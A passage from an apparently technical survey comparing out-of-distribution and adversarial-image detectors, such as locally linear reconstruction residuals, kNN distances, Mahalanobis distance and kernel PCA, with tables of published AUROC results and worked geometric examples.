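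Another possible remedy is to add a distance between codes to the reconstruction error. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained separate autoencoders on each MNIST digit, with codes of between 2 and 798 numbers. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code lies from the average training code relative to the spread of the codes in that direction. They divided the distance and the reconstruction error each by its standard deviation on clean validation images, then added the two.

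The table gives some of their AUROCs.

| Normal digit | Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.861 | 0.912 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.807 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 2 | 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

In the main comparison, which uses one code size for each digit, adding the extra distance helped for eight of the ten digits. It hurt most for the digit 5, where the comparison used a two-number code, the best size for reconstruction error alone. With a 32-number code, the combined score for that digit did better than reconstruction error alone at any code size.

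The results for the digit 2 resemble the problem of too many neighbours. As the code grows, the autoencoder can reconstruct more kinds of input, and its error becomes less informative. The extra distance makes up for this when the code has 64 numbers, but not when it has 798. A few thousand training images of each digit are probably too few to estimate the spread of the codes in 798 dimensions.

The Mahalanobis distance is also unsuited to gaps between clusters. It measures distance from a single average, and a code between two clusters can be closer to that average than any normal code. Denouden and colleagues used one digit at a time, so their experiments hardly test this. Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances between codes are a reliable remedy, because an abnormal image can have nearly the same code as a normal one.

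### What each remedy catches

To compare the remedies, suppose the circle has a stored point every 20 degrees, except for a gap from −60 to 60 degrees, and K = 2. The first abnormal input is (0.5, 0), the midpoint of the chord across the gap. The second is the query at 5, with stored points every 0.1 up to 1.0. The third is the query (0.5, 1) from the earlier section on the weights, which the three neighbours (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) reconstruct exactly because K = 3 and D = 2. The last column of the table shows a clean input at (1, 0), on the circle in the middle of the gap.

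Each score raises an alarm if it exceeds its highest value on ordinary inputs in the well-covered part of the same store. The table gives this limit in brackets unless it is close to zero. For the third query, ordinary inputs are those on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 0).

| Score | Midpoint of the gap | Query past the edge | More neighbours than dimensions | Clean input in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
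| Residual alone | missed: 0 | missed: 0 | missed: 0 | false alarm: 0.50 |
| Non-negative weights | missed: 0 | caught: 4.00 | caught: 0.95 | false alarm: 0.50 |
| Regulariser with Δ = 0.1 | missed: 0 | caught: 3.93 | caught: 0.71 | false alarm: 0.50 |
| Rank limited to 1 | missed: 0 | missed: 0 | caught: 0.97 | false alarm: 0.50 |
| Residual plus average kNN distance | caught: 0.87 (0.19) | caught: 4.05 (0.05) | caught: 1.32 (1.00) | false alarm: 1.50 (0.19) |
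| Cap on distance to furthest neighbour | caught: 0.87 (0.35) | caught: 4.10 (0.10) | missed: 1.80 (2.00) | false alarm: 1.00 (0.35) |
| Cap on largest weight | missed: 0.5 (1) | caught: 41 (1) | caught: 10 (1) | no alarm: 0.5 (1) |

Adding the kNN distance is the only change that catches all three inputs. But the clean input in the gap scores higher than the midpoint, so any threshold that accepts the clean input also accepts the midpoint. The score can indicate that the store has no examples nearby, but not which inputs there are normal. If 3% of clean inputs fall in the gap and all of them score above the other clean inputs, they account for three-fifths of the false alarms allowed at a 5% rate.

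The kNN distance can also miss small displacements. If the third query moves down to (0.5, 0.5), its average kNN distance falls to 0.98, just below the limit, although the query is still five times as far from the line as the noisy neighbour at (1, 0.1). In the 20-dimensional sphere example, the double exposure was closer to its neighbours than a clean input was. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tries to make the distance more useful by training the network's features with a constraint on the subspace they use.

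Correcting for local spacing can undo the benefit. *A Peer-Relative Representation Learning Framework for Energy Inefficiency Identification* (2026), which looks for wasteful mobile-network sites, divides the average distance to the neighbours by the average distance between them. This works well for inputs past an edge, where the query at 5 scores 40.5 and ordinary inputs score about 0.5. But the midpoint between two neighbours scores exactly 0.5 whether they are 20 degrees apart or 120, so the corrected score cannot detect the gap.

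*REB* (2023), a method for finding industrial defects, corrects for spacing using each stored point's distance to its own neighbours, much as *Novelty Detection with GAN* does. This avoids the problem here, because the stored points at the edge of the gap have close neighbours on their other side. The midpoint then scores 1.7 and ordinary inputs about 0.5, but the clean input in the gap scores even higher than the midpoint, at 1.9.

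A cap on neighbour distance catches mostly the same inputs as the kNN distance does. Saul and Roweis mention limiting both the number of neighbours and their distance from the input. If this leaves too few neighbours, a detector should raise an alarm rather than search further away, because a wider search would again allow inputs in the gap to be reconstructed from points on either side of it. The cap missed the third query because ordinary inputs in that store have neighbours up to 2 units away.

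Saul and Roweis suggest looking for very large weights, and a cap on the weights is based on that suggestion. The cap can't detect the midpoint of a gap. It correctly doesn't flag the clean input at (1, 0), but it wrongly flags some other clean inputs in the gap. For example, the nearest neighbours of the clean input at 30 degrees are the points at 60 and 80 degrees, and the weights are 2.35 and −1.35, which exceed the limit of 1 in size.

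Near copies among the stored examples cause large weights, and therefore false alarms, even where the data are dense. If the two neighbours are film frames at 1.000 and 1.001, reconstructing a clean input at 1.05 takes weights of −49 and 50, so it is worth removing near copies before checking the weights.

Measuring reconstruction error on network features instead of pixels may help detect some double exposures, because averaging two photographs does not generally average their activations. An attacker who can adjust the pixels freely may still be able to produce an image whose activations are at the midpoint between those of the two photographs.

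Bouman and Heskes advise autoencoder users to search for abnormal inputs that the model reconstructs well, using an optimiser if the latent code has too many dimensions to check on a grid. For the locally linear residual, such inputs are easy to construct by averaging stored examples that are far apart or by extending the line between two neighbours past the edge of the data. One can then check whether the detector flags them.

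## Off-distribution images: what the measurements show

No published experiment appears to use the exact LLE residual, with least-squares weights that sum to one, to detect off-distribution images. The closest is a score that also rebuilds each image from its neighbours but sets the weights by a fixed rule. Most other evidence comes from measuring an image's distance to a single plane or curved surface fitted to all the normal data.

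### Weights set by distance

Ouyang, Echizen and Seo (2023), in *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance*, train an autoencoder on normal images and describe each image by the activations in its compressed code. To score a new image, they find its nearest neighbours among the training codes and rebuild its code as a weighted sum of theirs. The score is the squared distance between the code and this sum. The weights add up to one, as in LLE. But LLE picks the weights that make the error as small as possible, while here each weight depends only on how close the neighbour is:

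wⱼ = exp(−|x − ηⱼ|²/2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−|x − ηₖ|²/2σ²).

The paper's text describes this rule, with a width σ found by binary search. The final printed formula omits the exponential and the minus sign, so more distant neighbours get more weight. For neighbours at distances 1 and 2, with σ = 1, the rule above gives weights of 0.82 and 0.18, while the printed formula gives 0.2 and 0.8. This is probably a misprint, since an earlier equation uses the Gaussian form, but the paper doesn't make clear which version produced the results.

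The fixed rule never gives negative weights, so an input far beyond its neighbours gets a large score, as it does with the convex variant of LLE. An input midway between two distant neighbours still gets a score of zero. Having more neighbours than features is less of a problem, because the rule never adjusts the weights to fit the input. This helps with short autoencoder codes, where least-squares weights could easily reconstruct any input.

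The table gives AUROCs for three collections of normal images: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB German road signs. Kernel density is the average Gaussian similarity between an input and the whole training set.

| Normal images | Outliers | Kernel density | Local outlier factor | Mahalanobis distance | kNN distance | Distance-weighted reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
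| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.933 | 0.879 | 0.971 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.998 | 0.701 | 0.901 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| GTSRB | Noise | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.713 | 0.605 | 0.770 |
| GTSRB | MNIST | 0.718 | 0.959 | 0.979 | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 0.626 | 0.787 | 0.624 | 0.862 | 0.915 |

The reconstruction score came first in six of the seven comparisons. The exception was CIFAR-10 against noise, where the local outlier factor scored slightly higher in the results table, although Ouyang and colleagues write that the reconstruction score won. All the outliers are random noise or images from a different collection, which makes them easy to detect. Photographs of lorries look very different from handwritten digits, for example, and the kNN distance already reaches 0.971 on that task. The most informative comparison is probably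 road signs against CIFAR-10, since both are small colour photographs. The reconstruction score beat the kNN distance there by 0.053, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report K or the variation between runs, so it is hard to know how much of this gain would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

The result for road signs against noise is surprising, because noise should be the easiest outlier to detect. The cause may be the autoencoder, which was not trained on noise and may give it much the same code as a dark or blurred sign. No score computed from the codes could then separate them.

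Ouyang and colleagues also looked at the normal images with the highest scores. These included digits with extra strokes or missing parts, photographs that cut off part of a cat or a horse, and road signs that were dark, blurred or partly hidden. The method was designed for cleaning data sets, where finding such images is useful, but in a detector they would be false alarms.

### Why a plain reconstruction error fails on classifier features

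Many image detectors use the features of a trained classifier, usually the activations just before its final layer. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) reported in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* that reconstruction error in this feature space was a very effective score. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the simplest version of this score hardly works on ImageNet. When they fitted one 256-dimensional plane to the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the errors of normal images and outliers largely overlapped.

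Their explanation starts by splitting the error into two factors. Let h be the feature vector of an image, μ the average over the training images, and θ the angle between h − μ and the plane. Then

error = |h − μ| × sin θ.

As hoped, the angle θ tends to be larger for outliers. But the length |h − μ| tends to be larger for normal images, which raises their error as well. For example, a normal image with a length of 20 and sin θ = 0.3 has an error of 6, the same as an outlier with a length of 15 and sin θ = 0.4. Guan and colleagues trace the difference in length to the individual features, which vary more among normal images, but they leave open why.

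Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reaches a similar conclusion about autoencoders that rebuild feature vectors. An autoencoder with ReLU units is linear apart from a constant within each region of the space, so its output there can be written as Γx + B. The error then satisfies

|x − (Γx + B)| ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ |x| + |B|.

The reconstruction error for a very short vector can't be much more than |B|, whatever the image shows. The bound allows long vectors to have large errors but doesn't require it. Classifiers tend to respond more weakly to unfamiliar images, so outliers often have short vectors, which are easy to reconstruct.

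The effect can be large. Zhou used the 100 kinds of object in CIFAR-100 as normal data and compared an autoencoder's error on pixels with its error on classifier features. The outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, which shows objects, and from LSUN and iSUN, which show scenes. The last column shows the feature error divided by the length of the feature vector.

| Outliers | Pixel error | Feature error | Feature error divided by length |
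|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 0.892 | 0.367 | 0.986 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 0.894 | 0.801 | 0.952 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.700 | 0.075 | 0.981 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.933 | 0.805 | 0.957 |
| iSUN | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.948 |

An AUROC of 0.075 means the normal image had the larger error in more than 92% of pairs. Dividing the error by the length gave a very good score.

Pixel errors have a related weakness. *READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) found that an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had smaller errors on simple outliers than on normal images, and about the same errors on outliers that resembled normal images. Its errors were clearly larger only on outliers with richer content.

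The locally linear residual probably needs the same correction for length, at least when neighbouring feature vectors differ mainly in length. Suppose the neighbours are at (4, 0), (5, 0) and (6, 0), so their hull is a line through the origin. An outlier at (4, 2) has a residual of 2. An outlier at (1, 0.5), in the same direction but a quarter as long, has a residual of 0.5. Dividing each residual by the length of the outlier's vector gives both a score of 0.45. If the hull passes far from the origin, a short vector can have a large residual, so the problem may not arise.

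### Comparison with neighbour distance on ImageNet

Guan and colleagues divide the error by |h| but still describe the separation as weak, so they use the normalised error to adjust another score, which they multiply by one minus that error. They mainly use the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the classifier's class outputs, which tends to be higher for familiar images. This may work well because outliers have shorter vectors, and the energy score can restore some of the useful information lost when dividing by length.

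Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scale every feature vector to length one, then use kernel PCA to fit a curved surface instead of a plane. Kernel PCA describes each image by a new list of numbers that reflects its similarity to other images, and fits a plane to those lists. This plane corresponds to a curved surface among the original features. One version measures similarity to 2,048 training images, called landmarks.

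Both groups tested ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the normal data and the same four outlier collections: one of plants and animals, two of scenes and one of textures. None of the collections includes ImageNet categories. The table gives averages over the four. The two combined scores come from Guan and colleagues, and the rest come from Fang and colleagues. ReAct is the energy score after clipping unusually large activations.

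| Score | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| PCA error, raw features | 0.575 | 15.6% |
| PCA error, unit-length features | 0.839 | 41.6% |
| kNN distance, unit-length features | 0.850 | 46.0% |
| Kernel PCA error, random landmarks | 0.872 | 50.1% |
| Kernel PCA error, low-confidence landmarks | 0.910 | 61.9% |
| Energy score | 0.862 | 41.6% |
| Energy score combined with normalised PCA error | 0.888 | 50.5% |
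| ReAct | 0.930 | 68.6% |
| ReAct combined with normalised PCA error | 0.958 | 81.3% |

Scaling the features made by far the largest difference, raising the AUROC of the PCA error from 0.575 to 0.839. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, reports that the kNN distance also does notably worse on unscaled features. Comparing a residual on raw features with a kNN distance on scaled ones therefore mostly measures the effect of scaling.

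Once the features have the same length, the differences are modest. A single plane does slightly worse than the kNN distance, and a curved surface with random landmarks does slightly better. A locally linear residual also follows a curved surface, one flat patch at a time, so it might also reach an AUROC near 0.87, but nobody seems to have checked. The larger gain, to 0.910, came from choosing landmarks on which the classifier was least confident. Choosing those with the highest energy scores instead lowered the AUROC to 0.838. Fang and colleagues argue that random landmarks leave large gaps near the edge of the normal data. A detector's store of normal examples may have similar gaps, in which case a few hundred unusual but normal photographs could improve detection more than thousands of typical ones.

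The averages combine results that vary widely between outlier datasets. The kNN distance had an AUROC of 0.971 on textures but only 0.758 on one of the scene collections. Adding the normalised PCA error to the energy score raised the AUROC most on textures, from 0.860 to 0.926, and only from 0.829 to 0.840 on that scene collection. Texture close-ups look unlike most ImageNet photographs, while scenes often contain objects that also appear in ImageNet.

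Kernel PCA also worked better on features from deeper layers. With low-confidence landmarks, its AUROC was 0.679 on features from the first of ResNet-50's four main blocks, 0.805 on the third and 0.910 on the last. On a vision transformer, the two kernel PCA scores had AUROCs of 0.873 and 0.889, still ahead of the kNN distance at 0.867 but behind the Mahalanobis distance at 0.907.

Kernel PCA also needs much less time and storage, scoring an image in 0.2 milliseconds with 83 megabytes, compared with about 16 milliseconds and 20 gigabytes for the kNN distance over all 1.28 million training images. The locally linear residual needs the same search and stored data as the kNN distance, so it would have to detect noticeably more to justify the extra time and storage.

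### Outliers that resemble the normal data

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on four collections of small photographs. They sorted the outlier collections into near, mid and far by their distance from the normal images in the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and text. For each setting, they identified the group of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The 22 scores included several reconstruction errors, but not the LLE residual or the plain kNN distance.

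The results depended on the network. With pretrained and fine-tuned vision transformers, reconstruction and residual scores were in the leading group at all three distances. The kernel PCA error was especially consistent at the middle distance, where it was in the leading group for three of the four collections. With convolutional networks trained from scratch, scores based on the classifier's outputs did best on near outliers, and scores that compare features with classes or class boundaries did best on far ones.

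Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect this to how tightly the features of each class cluster. In the convolutional networks, each class's features nearly collapsed to a single point. This would explain the result, because a cluster that has shrunk to a point has no tangent directions, so a residual adds little to the distance from the point. The transformers' features varied more within each class, which left a surface to measure distance from.

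Their results were also better with local planes than with global ones. Using a separate plane for the predicted class, instead of one plane for all the data, improved the PCA error in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on transformers. A locally linear residual is more local still, but it uses a plane determined by the input's neighbours and doesn't need class labels.

Even the "near" outliers in this benchmark come from different collections than the normal images. Ahmadian and colleagues used a harder test, in which the outliers are unfamiliar birds, flowers, food and tissue from the same collections as the normal images. Besides their own score, they tested Nizan and Tal's k-NNN, which applies PCA to the neighbours of an input's nearest neighbour and gives more weight to differences in directions where those points vary little. The table shows AUROCs with an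 unmodified vision transformer.

| Novel images | kNN distance | k-NNN | Ahmadian and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 0.660 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| Flower species | 0.803 | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| Dishes of food | 0.633 | 0.665 | 0.664 |
| Tumour tissue | 0.622 | 0.749 | 0.802 |

Local geometry helped on all four tasks, but the table supports the locally linear residual less strongly than it appears to, because Ahmadian and colleagues ran k-NNN with a setting that treats every feature separately. With that setting, k-NNN could stretch or shrink the feature axes but could not follow a surface that runs diagonally between them. Their own score has the same restriction. They also tried a version that can represent tilted directions, and it did no better, perhaps because ten or so neighbours are too few to estimate those directions in 768 dimensions. The residual also has to find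 tilted directions from a similar number of neighbours.

The advantage also shrank after the further training on normal images that had helped the kNN distance so much. After that training, the kNN distance had an average AUROC 0.022 higher than k-NNN and 0.027 lower than the paper's own score. On food, it had the highest AUROC of the three, at 0.805. Further training probably pulls similar normal images together, so that novel images are further away in every direction and plain distance is enough to detect them.

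*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2026) fits one subspace to normal features and another to known outliers, then compares the two reconstruction errors. This improves detection substantially, but there is no guarantee yet for outliers unlike those in training.

*Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) has the broadest comparison between distance from a surface and distance to neighbours, with a benchmark of 73 experiments covering unfamiliar objects, industrial defects, medical scans and changes of image style. Its method looks for "invariants", functions of the features that stay nearly constant over the normal data, and flags inputs for which these functions change. A linear invariant measures displacement from a plane, and a non-linear one measures it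 from a curved surface.

The standard score based on the two nearest neighbours had a mean AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.865 for linear invariants. When Doorenbos and colleagues added up neighbour distances from three layers of the network, dividing each by its typical value, the mean rose to 0.862. Most of the apparent advantage of linear invariants therefore seems to come from using several layers. Non-linear invariants reached 0.872, and adding the neighbour distance to them gave 0.879. This gain is small, but it is consistent with the two scores missing different inputs. The combination did worse than linear invariants on industrial defects (0.858 against 0.913), where there were few normal images to learn from.

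Another experiment increased the number of CIFAR-10 classes in the normal data. All the leading methods got worse at detecting the classes left out, while the invariant-based scores still detected most images from a visually different collection. If all the normal images show cats, being a cat is an invariant, and a dog violates it. Once the normal data include cats, horses and deer, the surface has to cover many kinds of animal, and a dog may well lie close to it.

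## Adversarial images: leaving the manifold, staying on it, and landing on the wrong part of it

An adversarial image usually starts as a clean image on or near the manifold. The residual can detect it only if the attack moves it in a direction normal to the manifold, and far enough to stand out among clean images. Experiments show that most attacks move images in normal directions, but there is much weaker evidence that they move them far enough.

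### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues measured the direction on two collections of 28 × 28 images. One contained printed letters from A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Because they had the program, they knew that collection's manifold exactly. The other was EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, whose manifold they had to approximate. They ran a standard attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.3 of the brightness range and stopped once the classifier's label changed.

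A search for the closest image to each adversarial letter that the program could produce in the same font almost always returned the original letter. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, so the perturbation left the manifold almost at right angles.

For the handwritten characters, let x be the clean image and x̃ the adversarial one. They found the 50 clean images nearest to x̃, subtracted x from each, and used least squares to project x̃ onto the flat subspace through x that these differences span. This subspace is the affine hull of x and the 50 neighbours, so the distance they measured from x̃ to it is the locally linear residual of x̃, without a regulariser and with x added to the neighbours. This distance was again about equal to the length of the perturbation.

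The right angle is less surprising than it sounds, because random changes to the pixels are also nearly perpendicular to the manifold. In an image with 784 pixels, the component of a random perturbation perpendicular to a 50-dimensional subspace has about 97% of the perturbation's length. For the printed letters, which vary in six directions once the letter and font are fixed, the figure is over 99%.

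Stutz and colleagues also give a reason to expect normal directions. A classifier's loss measures how wrong its output is, and training makes the loss close to zero on ordinary images. Suppose the expected loss g is constant on the manifold around x. For any nearby point x′ on the manifold,

0 = g(x′) − g(x) ≈ ∇g(x) · (x′ − x),

where the gradient ∇g(x) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. As x′ approaches x, the difference x′ − x becomes a tangent direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to every tangent direction. An attack that follows the gradient therefore leaves the manifold at a right angle.

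The argument assumes that the loss is constant along the manifold near x. Where the classifier makes mistakes on ordinary images, or where two classes meet, the loss changes along the manifold and the gradient can have a tangent component. The argument also covers only the first small step of the attack and doesn't determine how far the attack has to go.

### What the clean original contributes

Stutz and colleagues found in supplementary measurements that ordinary adversarial images were clearly separate from untouched test images. They warn that this separation "cannot be exploited for detection", because they had both the adversarial image and its clean original, while a detector has only the image it receives.

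The measured distance depends heavily on whether the neighbours include the original image x. If they do, x is at distance zero from the hull, however sharply the manifold bends and however noisy the image is, so all of the measured distance comes from the attack. If they don't, the clean image already has its ordinary residual, and the attack adds to that at roughly a right angle. Suppose the attack moves the image by 1 and the clean residual is 5. The distance rises from 0 to 1 when x is among the neighbours, but only from 5 to √26 ≈ 5.10 when it isn't, which is within the normal range if other clean images have residuals between 4 and 6.

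Adding the original to the store would not solve the problem, because the adversarial image would then look more normal than new clean images. Its residual would be at most 1, while theirs would still be about 5 because their originals are not in the store.

Stutz and colleagues also tried centring the 50 neighbours on their own average, so that the subspace no longer had to contain x. But they still projected the perturbation x̃ − x, as if the attack had started from the average. They call this choice crucial, because the perturbation is so small that x and x̃ have almost the same projection. They don't report the ordinary residuals of the two images, but these would probably have been close as well. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about the direction of attacks, but almost none about how many attacks a detector would catch.

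### Short steps off the manifold, long steps along it

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, compared unrestricted attacks with attacks that had to stay on the manifold and attacks that had to stay off it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder. For each image, they slightly changed each number in the autoencoder's code, one at a time, and used the plane spanned by the resulting image changes to approximate the manifold near that image.

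The table gives the average length of the perturbations that changed the label, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. The unrestricted lengths follow from the others. The last column is √(D/d), where d is the dimension of the plane. This is the multiple to expect if the classifier's most sensitive direction were random.

| Images | Dimension of the plane | Unrestricted | Off the plane | On the plane | Expected on the plane |
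|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 1.03 times as long | 3.68 (3.64 times) | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 1.01 times as long | 1.87 (6.23 times) | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.15 | 1.02 times as long | 0.849 (5.70 times) | 6.5 times |

Forcing an attack off the plane therefore barely lengthens the perturbation, while confining it to the plane makes the perturbation roughly four to six times as long. The perturbations on the plane also look more meaningful. One of them coloured an aeroplane and shortened its wings, and the classifier then labelled it a bird.

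Shamir and colleagues explain the difference with their "dimpled manifold" model. In this model, the decision boundary, the surface on which the classifier's label changes, moves very close to the manifold early in training. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A short step off the manifold is therefore enough to cross the boundary, but a step along the manifold has to reach a place where the boundary crosses the manifold.

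The last column suggests a simpler explanation for much of the effect, which is that attacks may leave the manifold mostly because nearly every direction leads off it. For small changes to the input, a classifier's output is nearly linear, so it is most sensitive in one direction. If that direction were random, very little of it would lie in the plane. The measured multiple exceeds the expected one only for CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar comparison for the unrestricted perturbations. They suggest that MNIST falls short because even a linear classifier can recognise its digits.

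The reason hardly matters for the residual, since more than 90% of the squared length of the unrestricted perturbations was normal to the plane in all three collections. The bigger problem is how short they are. The autoencoders rebuilt clean test images with average errors of 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, which are about 2, 26 and 260 times the lengths of the unrestricted perturbations. A perpendicular perturbation of 0.30 would raise an error of 7.88 to less than 7.89. (The mean squared errors in the same work imply smaller distances, of about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, but for the photographs even these exceed the perturbations.)

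A locally linear residual could have a lower floor than the residuals of these autoencoders, which Shamir and colleagues trained on only two kinds of object for each photograph collection. They didn't measure the locally linear residual. They also projected known perturbations, so they too had access to the clean originals.

### Adversarial images on the manifold

A perturbation along the manifold can be several times as long as one that leaves it and still add almost nothing to the residual. Stutz and colleagues produced adversarial images of this kind with generative networks, each trained on a single class so that the altered image would keep its true label. They found these much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial images. In the 50-neighbour measurement, they were closer to the manifold than ordinary adversarial images, and where the generative network was good, they were hard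 to distinguish from unaltered test images.

Stutz and colleagues call these images generalisation errors. The data source could have produced any image on the manifold, so when the classifier mislabels one, it makes the same kind of mistake as on a test image, except that an attacker has searched for it.

Their experiments support this. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks on the printed letters hardly changed unless the training included adversarial images. For pictures of clothing, the link between test error and the success of on-manifold attacks was weaker. They attribute this to generative networks that did not reproduce the real data closely enough. Training on the on-manifold adversarial images also reduced the test error, especially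 when there were few other training images.

If they are right, the remedy for these inputs is a better classifier. A residual computed from pixels would not detect them, because the images are normal.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), often known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues found errors on a manifold they knew exactly. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points, but a search confined to the spheres still found some. On the inner sphere, the error nearest to a random point was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

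The residual can't detect these errors. A sphere looks the same from every point on it, so if the store is a random sample drawn independently of the classifier, the residual at a misclassified point has the same distribution as at any other point on that sphere. Averaged over possible stores, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Changing K or the regulariser, or enlarging the store, doesn't change this.

Gilmer and colleagues also prove that errors on a high-dimensional sphere can't be both common and far away. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

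Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4 = 0.10. Even at one error in ten million it is only 0.23. The errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of the sphere's area lies near the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area has to reach almost that far.

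Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on this data set there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic" of adversarial examples. It is less clear how far this applies to photographs, because the spheres have 499 tangent directions and only one normal direction, whereas images have far more normal than tangent directions. In experiments with n from 10 to 90, the same search found no errors on the spheres. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59, while the errors of a real network with an error rate of 0.7% lay at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as they are.

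These errors are also avoidable in principle. A simpler network suited to the problem learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data. When trained on only one million points, it made no errors in 20 million random tests but still had adversarial examples on the spheres. This agrees with Stutz and colleagues' view that on-manifold robustness is a matter of generalisation.

### From pixels to features

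A network can amplify a tiny change in the pixels, so small perturbations may be easier to detect in a residual computed from a late layer's activations. But the perturbed image's activation can land among those of the wrong class, which reconstruct it well and so leave a small residual.

For example, suppose one class has stored activations at (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1), another has them at (10, −1), (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the label changes halfway between the two classes. With K = 2, if an attack pushes an activation from (0, 0) to (6, 0), the residual is 4. If it pushes the activation to (9.9, 0), the residual is only 0.1. The second attack is harder to detect, even though it changes the activation more and produces a more confident mistake.

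In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) studied where adversarial activations land. They tested two MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network with four attacks, each of which kept a different measure of the change to the image small: the number of altered pixels, the sum of the absolute changes, the straight-line distance from the original, or the largest change to any pixel. At each layer, they found the training activations nearest to each adversarial image's activation, drawn only from its correct class and the class the network assigned it, and counted how many belonged to the correct class.

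In early layers, most of the neighbours usually belonged to the correct class. The attack that limited the largest change to any pixel had the strongest effect in later layers. Almost all the neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers in the CIFAR-10 network and one of the MNIST networks, but only at the end in the other MNIST network. With the attacks that limited the sum of the changes or the straight-line distance, the correct class often still supplied most of the neighbours near the last hidden layer, even though the network then gave the wrong label. The attack that altered the fewest pixels ended with slightly more neighbours from the wrong class.

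Perturbation size doesn't explain these differences. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation's average straight-line length was 1.46 for the attack that limited the largest change and 0.21 for the one that minimised length, but 2.19 for the attack on the fewest pixels, which moved the neighbours much less. A better explanation may be how far each attack continues after the label changes. The attack that limited the largest change looked for the most misleading image within its limit, while the attack on the fewest pixels stopped at the first wrong label.

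In a separate measurement, Pócoš and colleagues projected each adversarial activation onto the convex hull of its neighbours. The distance to this projection is the convex version of the locally linear residual, but they discarded it and kept only the weights. They used the weights to blend the corresponding training images, and measured how far the blend was from each class in pixel space. The blend moved towards the wrong class from layer to layer, gradually in one MNIST network and mostly in the last few layers of the other two networks. These results don't show whether the residual in activation space was large.

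Adversarial activations were thoroughly mixed with those of ordinary test images, with some separation in the last layers. Noise patterns that the networks confidently assigned to a class were well separated at every layer. A neighbour-based score would probably catch the noise much more easily than the adversarial images.

### Comparing the neighbours' classes across layers

A different test uses the neighbour counts to check whether the layers agree with each other and with the final label. An input is suspicious if most of its neighbours are cats in the early layers and dogs in the late ones, because its apparent class has changed on the way through the network. It is also suspicious if most of its neighbours are cats in every layer but the final label is "dog". This test can flag an input even when its activations are close to the stored ones.

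Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, turned this into a score. At each layer, they count the classes among an input's k nearest neighbours and compare the counts with those of clean inputs that received the same label. If kᵢ neighbours belong to class i, and clean inputs with this label have an average share πᵢ of such neighbours, the deviation is

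T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ/(kπᵢ)).

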